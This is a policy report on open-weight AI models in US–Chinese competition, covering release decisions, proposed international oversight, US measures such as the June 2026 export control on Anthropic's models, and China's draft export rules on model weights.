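# Open-weight AI models in US–Chinese competition, and the prospects for international authority over their release

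## What is an open-weight model, and who decides whether one is released?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model without asking the developer for anything. The companies behind many of the best-known AI systems instead keep the weights on their own servers, and customers reach the models through an app or a programming interface.

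The United States and China both see freely downloadable models as a source of influence abroad. Most of the capable ones are currently Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Researchers in both countries also think that some models may prove too dangerous to release openly. Someone must therefore be able to refuse to release a model, and for now that is usually the company that built it.

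### Weights, code and data

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. The program that carries out the arithmetic is comparatively short, and much of it is common knowledge. The weights are the expensive part, so a developer that posts them gives away what it paid to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

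Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models. A company may keep a model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. It may let the public use the model through a single app, let programmers send requests to it from their own software (through an API), or let customers fine-tune it through that API, which means training it a little further on their own examples. All four levels count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. The fifth level is open-weight, which includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two cover developers that also publish training data and code, with or without limits on use.

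Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, now has a definition for AI too. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but must then describe them fully. Few well-known models come close to meeting this definition. Llama, for example, comes without its training code and under a licence that restricts what users may do. People who download an open-weight model can therefore use and alter it, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch and still depend on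 the developer for the next version.

### What a downloader can do

Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model on a machine with no internet connection. A hospital or ministry can therefore use it to process confidential records without sending them to a foreign company. Some models fit on a personal device, while the largest need computing power that few organisations own. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for business users by the law firm Cooley, explains that those without enough computing power can buy access from specialist firms that host open-weight models. These firms may be independent of the developer.

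The downloader can also fine-tune the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI, gives the example of fine-tuning for languages with few speakers, which a commercial developer may never support. And the downloader can pass the file on, altered or not, to people the developer has never heard of.

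A licence can forbid some of this, but it may be hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly put to such use in China. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as evidence that physical possession of the weights matters more than the legal terms.

### Why release is a policy question

Unlike most product launches, the publication of weights cannot be undone. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. But copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain available. The developer also cannot repair a flaw in those copies, since each user chooses whether to install an update.

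The other property is that a developer cannot make people who later hold a model's weights keep the safeguards built into it. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said in a 2024 report that developers who publish weights give up the ability to control or see what users do with the model.

The developer of a closed model can shut off access to it after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) describes a case from June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If the weights had been public, the order would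 not have stopped anyone who already had them from running the models.

Wrongly releasing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. This is a reason for caution, but hardly a reason to refuse every release. Delay also has drawbacks, and Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

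### Who decides today

By default, the developer decides whether to release a model's weights, subject to any applicable national law. Most places have had little law on the subject. According to Cooley, many legal frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight from closed models. The European Union's AI Act does, and it mostly treats open models more leniently, exempting providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties.

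The US government's review of new frontier models (the most capable in existence) is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A year earlier, the White House science adviser had spoken against export controls on such models (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *White House Official*). China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content and users' rights. A Chinese draft of October 2026 would put some weights under export control.

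The decision therefore falls to companies, which disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might give real help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which the company published for anyone to download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues concede, and because Anthropic was selling access to Opus 4 at the time. Still, outsiders had no common standard for judging whether either company was wrong.

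OpenAI was more careful that summer, but it also decided for itself whether its model was safe to release. The company delayed its first open-weight model since 2019 on safety grounds, tested it against its own risk framework, reported that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold, and published it in August.

Another problem with leaving release decisions to individual developers is that none of them is responsible for the total risk from all releases. A popular test for a release is its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Each release may pass that test easily because the previous one set the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increments can add up to a large total.

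A closed model's weights could also become public without anyone's permission if a thief copied and posted them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

### Five steps of ceded authority

Others besides the developer and its government could have a say in whether a model is released, and the possible arrangements can be ranked by how much say they would have.

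1. Each state tells the other in advance when one of its developers is about to publish a powerful model.
2. Evaluators from both states test the model together before release, and the developer or its government then decides.
3. The two states agree on thresholds above which weights stay private, and each state applies them to its own developers.
4. Each state requires a national licence for publication and lets international inspectors check how it grants licences.
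5. An international body can forbid a release, and both states must obey.

The steps need not come in this order. Two governments could agree on a threshold without ever testing a model together. They could also take the more advanced steps for a handful of frontier models and leave the thousands of smaller ones alone, which is roughly the scope of Tse and colleagues' framework.

Notification (step 1) requires a state to give up little except the ability to surprise the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a hypothetical path towards a US–Chinese treaty. The two governments would warn each other of training runs and deployments above an agreed size, and once a year would exchange confidential accounts of their most consequential systems, leaving out weights and algorithms.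 Even this step depends on each government knowing what its own developers are doing, which it may not. If the American review does leave out open-weight models, the US government could learn of a release at the same time as China's.

Allies have already tried joint testing (step 2). In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes as proof that public bodies can audit models and share what they find. Joint testing is harder between rivals because of access. Thorough tests may require the weights themselves, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Sharing the weights with a rival does the developer no harm if the model is then released, since the rival would soon have had them anyway. But if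 the tests go badly, the rival already holds a model that everyone has just agreed is too dangerous to publish. Scher and colleagues avoid this by giving the testing to a joint technical body and barring each state from models it did not train, unless the owner agrees.

To agree on thresholds (step 3), states would have to choose what to measure. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (counted in FLOP), is the easiest measure to write into a rule. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the level that had emerged by 2024 for extra scrutiny, and defends it as a stand-in for capability because regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is four times their limit but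 one twenty-fifth of the level Belfield describes. Their limit applies to training, not release, but the gap suggests how much the choice of threshold would affect which models are covered. Any threshold would also become outdated, because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute each year.

A threshold could instead be based on a model's measured abilities. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set out such thresholds for open-weight models. They argue that these should be stricter than the thresholds for closed models, whose developers can still watch for misuse and intervene. Whichever measure the states chose, each would judge its own companies, and the other would have to trust its assessments.

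Inspected licensing (step 4) is meant to remove that need for trust, and it involves two transfers of power. The first happens inside each country, where a regulator takes the decision from the developer. Under what Belfield calls a "release gate", officials use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model or require the company to do more. In the United States such a gate might be unconstitutional, because it is unclear whether weights are protected speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

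The second transfer of authority is to international inspectors. Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency monitor the national regimes, and that only states with a certified regime be allowed to import advanced AI chips. The usual precedent for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which checks what states do with nuclear material but does not decide whether they may build a reactor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) questions whether diplomacy could keep pace with AI development and warns that industry could capture an agency of this kind.

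*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that the other is keeping the rules, typically by detecting violations. An unlicensed open release is easy to detect because the file is public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. Inspectors would have to check test records, licensing decisions and perhaps the computers on which developers train their models before publication, and these are what companies and governments most want to keep private.

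In the steps so far, each state keeps the final decision on its own developers' models. A binding veto (step 5) gives that decision to an international arbiter above both states. Even the far-reaching treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted does not quite do this. Its coalition would have to approve every training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it could block training but not release. The council in charge would initially consist of the United States and China and could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either state could block a change to the rules. Scher and colleagues add that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

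The US and Chinese governments each have reasons to want more open models from their own country. How much international authority over the release of these models could either government accept while using them to compete with the other?

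## What does US policy say about open-weight models, and what has Washington done?

The fullest American statement on open models is a section of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The section gives its reasons in fewer than 200 words and then recommends five measures. AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduces the text.

### The open-model section of the AI Action Plan

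Most of the plan's argument concerns users at home. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider, businesses and public bodies can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics can run experiments that need the weights. The plan later claims that open models also have "geostrategic value", and supports this with a single sentence saying they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research.

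On this reasoning, the value comes from adoption, so an American open model that few people abroad used would have little value, and a Chinese model that became a standard would benefit China. The plan does not explicitly make the point about China, but it does call for "leading open models founded on American values".

The section does not say which values. The section before it calls for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. "American values" therefore seems to mean mainly free speech, as this administration understands it. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, Meta had already appealed to American values when Congress was considering AI export controls under President Biden, arguing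 that such controls would deprive the United States of a chance to embed its values in the technology.

The plan says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". This policy has no legal force, and "fundamentally" leaves some room for exceptions. Developers' discretion covers both open and closed models, but less than a year later the Commerce Department overrode a developer's decision about two closed models.

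The five measures are modest next to the claim of geostrategic value. The government was to:

- help create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme;
- put NAIRR on a lasting footing;
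- publish a new research and development plan for AI;
- have the telecommunications agency NTIA bring companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

None of these pays a company to publish weights, and none promotes American open models abroad.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews what the administration had done by 27 August 2026. The government had not created a market for computing power, though Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements for a private financing scheme. NAIRR had made more progress, supporting more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students with contributions from 13 agencies and 28 private organisations. CAISI had tested several Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and had worked with its British counterpart to assess Kimi K3's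 hacking ability. How agencies use these results is not public. A separate programme to export American AI technology had drawn 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not yet named any packages for priority support. The government has therefore done much less to get American open models used abroad, which is where their geostrategic value would have to come from, than to help American researchers and study the competition.

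### The policy before the plan

The plan's preference for openness was consistent with the previous administration's position. NTIA's 2024 report, written for President Biden, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting the publication of weights. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence on the dangers that open models add to those that already exist, and to be ready to restrict the models if the evidence changed.

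In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule. Besides controlling advanced chips, it would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* stresses that the rule exempted models whose weights were public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a single foreign customer, but not to publish them online.

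In May 2025, before the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a rescission, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) more cautiously describes a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the government was not using the rule's export category for model weights when it first wanted to stop a model a year later.

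### The June 2026 control on Anthropic's models

The order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, came less than two weeks after President Trump set up a voluntary system for AI companies to cooperate with the government. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. With it, a user could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

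Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited export regulations that let it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

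Treating access to a model as an export was also new. Customers who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

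An essay in the *Harvard Law Review* predicted that the department would fall back on an argument about distillation. A rival could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, so access to the model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay argued that this reasoning is weak, because the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, slowly and imperfectly.

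Members of Congress (2026) from both parties sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June. One was whether the dangerous ability was unique to these models or also present in other public models, "including open weight models", that remained unrestricted. If other models had the ability, the order had inconvenienced Anthropic's customers without keeping it from anyone else. Even if they did not, the order may have delayed others from getting it only briefly. Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

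The control ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and to its own foreign staff. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he dropped it for both models, Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued a week earlier, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. In July the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

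*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the reversal as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic also accepted extra safeguards before the control ended. The order failed to keep foreigners from using the model, but it made Anthropic negotiate within three weeks, and other companies seem to have noticed. Also on 26 June, another American developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first. Forlini (2026) reports that officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them early access to one of its own models.

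The order also gave open models a selling point. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released strong ones at almost the same time, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations noted. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to consider open weights. An article in Lawfare presents several of these announcements as deliberate responses to American policy. A company can time an announcement in a few days but can hardly build a model that quickly, so the order probably affected marketing more than supply.

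### The July dispute over Chinese models

In July the government turned its attention to Chinese open models, particularly Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using deceptive queries on a large scale to copy a rival's model. He also said it had used Nvidia servers in Thailand that were subject to American export controls. A few hours later Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would go on the list, and noted that Beijing was apparently considering export limits of its own. Some US officials were also reportedly considering banning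 American companies from using Chinese open models.

These measures would have had different effects. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what American firms could supply to it, such as chips and software, but would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3. Only the reported ban was aimed at users, and it alarmed American industry the most.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, published a letter entitled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (NVIDIA, 2026). A later version has more than 200 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic is not a signatory to either version.

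The letter never mentions China. Its signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials not to treat all distillation as theft, since developers routinely use the technique to improve models. They admit that open weights carry risks, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot see.

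Many signatories stand to gain from open models. Tom's Hardware noted that all the model developers on the original list already publish weights. Nvidia sells chips that run open models and has its own, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 47.7 on an independent index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. But the longer list includes Google and OpenAI, whose main business is closed models, so self-interest in open weights cannot explain all of the support.

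Anthropic's chief executive replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights were public. This fits poorly with the Wilson Center's description of him as someone who regards open models as inherently unsafe. Amodei and the signatories disagree more narrowly, about what to do once an open model does have dangerous capabilities.

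The ban had apparently not happened by late October, when a Manhattan Institute paper on American open models noted that any company with servers, including Amazon and Microsoft, could offer Chinese models to its customers.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That exempted open models, including Chinese ones, as The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* reported, citing Bloomberg. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had threatened the makers of the Chinese models with sanctions. Officials said they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

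The exemption makes some sense for Chinese models, because the government has no obvious way to make Moonshot wait for its approval, but it is harder to defend for American ones. Under the present rule, the government reviews a model before release only if the developer will still be able to fix it afterwards. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it later publishes the weights, and that any mandatory review should expressly cover open models.

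The framework is formally voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The text was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would hinder any joint testing with another state.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The Accord creates no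 legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the two-page text, and nothing in it concerns publishing weights. The monitoring is supposed to continue "during training and deployment". A company can monitor a model on its own servers, but after the weights are published, most deployment happens on other people's machines. The Accord could still matter for open models, because an auditor or a board committee might object before the weights are released. But the company would make the decision, as under the Action Plan. The signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

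### What American law can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Public weights do not seem to be a suitable chokepoint, because the export regulations exclude widely available software. *Harvard Law Review* traces this exception to free-speech values.

The government's legal position is stronger before a model's weights are published. The weights are the technology itself, and according to the law review article, giving a foreigner access to them probably counts as a release under the export rules. Commerce would therefore have a stronger case for stopping a developer from posting a new model's weights than it had for stopping Anthropic's customers from asking Fable 5 questions. It would then face a free speech problem. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections,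 whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech.

A licence requirement would also ban open release in practice, because a developer that had to check who every recipient was could no longer offer a free download. An article in Just Security objects to export controls on these grounds, and adds that they do little about misuse inside the United States. It argues for judging each model separately.

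Chinese models are harder to control, since a company that posts its weights from China exports nothing from the United States. American officials can try to deny the company chips and rented servers, which is why the alleged use of Nvidia machines in Thailand mattered. They could also impose sanctions that forbid Americans to deal with it. But the main sanctions statute does not allow controls on "informational materials", and the customer who sued over the June order has argued that AI models fall within that exception. If a court agreed, the government would have trouble using sanctions to stop Americans from downloading free weights. An American ban also would not stop people in other countries from downloading them.

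### A safe harbour for American open models

Washington can try to offer the world better American models if it cannot remove Chinese ones from the market. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American work on open models would merely push users abroad towards Chinese ones. Hedlin wants safer American open models to become a national priority. The most developed proposal is *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

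The paper notes that American companies publish weights irregularly, so a business that builds on an American open model cannot know when, or whether, another will follow. The leading laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. They also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. Under the paper's proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection, or "safe harbour", would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Many companies could then host the models, and competition between them would push prices down, which is how Chinese models now win customers.

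Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote in response to Kimi that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from paying to develop the next frontier model. A duty to publish could discourage them further. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. The safe harbour would probably do less damage than Ball fears if laboratories were allowed to publish models somewhat behind their best, but models too far behind would not win customers from Chinese developers.

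The proposal also depends on the laboratories wanting the protection. One that earns most of its money from closed models could decline, and the companies with the strongest models may have the most to lose by accepting. Publishing weights would also give Chinese developers a good American model to study and build on, which makes it an odd condition for receiving help against copying.

The release schedule is also hard to combine with a safety test, because customers are supposed to be able to rely on the next release, yet an honest evaluator must be free to stop it. If a model failed, the laboratory would have to delay the release, or remove the dangerous abilities and publish a weaker model. Evaluators would know that American market share was at stake, which could make them lenient. The proposal would still require someone outside the company to approve an open model before release, a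 check that the government's own framework lacks. It would also make regular publication part of a legal bargain, which might make it harder for a later American government to promise another country that certain models would stay private.

For now there is no such bargain. Washington promotes American open models, mostly with research support and encouragement, and lets the companies decide whether to release them. It has been more willing to restrict the strongest closed models, partly because it can still shut those off. The United States has no working procedure for blocking an open release, so before it could share that decision with China or hand it to an international arbiter, it would have to take it from American developers.

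## What does Chinese policy say about open models, and how is Beijing limiting them?

Chinese leaders have praised openness in AI since before large language models existed. In October 2026, however, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of the strongest models. The licence would be almost automatic, at least at first, but the United States has no similar requirement.

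### Openness and control in the same texts

The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan, the 2017 national strategy. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the plan's drafters could not have had today's models in mind, because the Google paper that led to those models had come out only days earlier. The phrase then meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances between industries. Officials now also use it for open weights, but it has kept its wider meaning, so a Chinese leader who repeats it is not necessarily promising anything about weights.

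The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is similarly vague. The World AI Conference in Shanghai issued it on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable open-source platforms" and the sharing of technical documents, but never mentions model weights. It also calls for rules on open-source compliance and safety guidelines for open-source communities. It supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but does not explain which resources are sensitive or who decides, whereas the American plan left the choice to the developer. A passage on safety proposes "categorized and tiered management approaches", which Chinese scholars have since tried to work out for open models.

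President Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. But the second of his four points on AI was a demand to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control, a term that in Chinese policy covers more than an AI system acting on its own.

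Webster reads the speech as evidence that the Chinese government wants both development and security, admits that they can conflict, and has not decided how to balance them for open models. Its main regulation on generative AI also commits the state to "equal emphasis" on the two. Webster's reading seems better than treating one line of the speech as the policy. Webster adds that Beijing could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, officials presumably did not think that those models posed an unacceptable risk.

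Webster doubts that the Communist Party will close models down for fear of dissidents using them, though foreign observers often expect it to. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience must still go through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The models also have some political restrictions trained into their weights, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

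Open weights can even serve the government's idea of security, because a ministry that holds them can use them on classified files without sending anything abroad. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that a closed Chinese model would also keep the data in China, but its developer could cut off the service. This explains why the Chinese state would want the weights of Chinese models, but not why it should let foreigners have them too, since it could ask a company for a private copy. The case for releasing the weights worldwide has to rest on what China gains abroad and on the companies' commercial reasons.

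### Tiers, takeovers and the July meetings

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. According to Cheung and Wang, one speaker, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed dividing the technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only in a limited way under strict control.

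Other Chinese scholars had made similar suggestions. Huang Li proposed a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make the components of chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Her list is based on the harm a model could do if misused, while Chen's tiers are based on how much the technology matters to the state. The two would often cover the same models, but a world-leading model with no dangerous abilities would face Chen's export controls and stay off Huang's list.

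These were academic proposals, and a speech at a court roundtable has no legal force. By July, however, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's technology export controls, was discussing limits with the companies. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Officials at those meetings raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

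OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, citing two people involved in the talks, reports that the ministry discussed limiting exports of key training data and foreign downloads of model weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. Such a rule would have come close to ending open release, as would an American licence requirement. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned the regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

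The ministry was also worried about losing whole companies. Rong (2026), in *No Escape Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, traces the later rules partly to Manus, a start-up that became known in 2025 for its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off. The case showed that China could lose technology this way even if no weights were published online. The government had to use its review of foreign investment to stop the sale, whereas an export rule would have let it issue an earlier and clearer warning.

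Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Webster thought in August that Beijing might feel it had time. By his account, the leading Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the best American ones, so American developers would probably meet new dangers first. Chinese officials could then block the next release at home or ask for specific safeguards, but they would need some way of knowing about the release beforehand.

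### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM (2026) published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 and took comments until 15 November. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the rest medicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

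For large language models, the main rule concerns "core technologies". Rong lists three tests, and a model that meets any one of them would fall into the restricted category:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities place it among the top ten in the world.

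The export rule covers model weights. MOFCOM's spokesperson confirmed that installing a restricted model locally abroad counts as an export, and a company can only do that by sending the weights, according to CCTV News' *MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026). The rule's compute threshold is the same number the Biden administration chose for its abandoned AI Diffusion rule.

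A model of any size could also come under export control because of its training data. A developer would need a licence to export a model trained on data classed as "important" under China's data rules, and could not export one trained on "core data", the most sensitive class. Other prohibited exports include technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

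Technology for finding software flaws is only restricted, while the closely related technology for writing malicious code is prohibited. A strong general-purpose model may be able to do both. It is unclear from the spokesperson's answers whether one prohibited ability would be enough to bring the whole model under the prohibition. If so, Chinese developers might be unable to publish their strongest models, despite the draft's statements in favour of open source.

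The draft exempts most of the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. They would need no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or an online software subscription, or to offer lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The ministry is concerned with whether restricted technology leaves China. In June the US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite view, treating foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as an export.

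The draft does not control open models or other technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. If a company wants to open-source restricted technology in future, the draft would treat the release as an export, but the company could get an automatic licence. The ministry promises that such exports can in essence go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Export of 40 Technologies* (2026) also distinguishes between past and future releases.

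Companies could also get automatic licences for several other activities, such as building and running data centres abroad or doing joint research using foreign resources. The ministry promises further help with exports needed for cooperation among members of WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in July.

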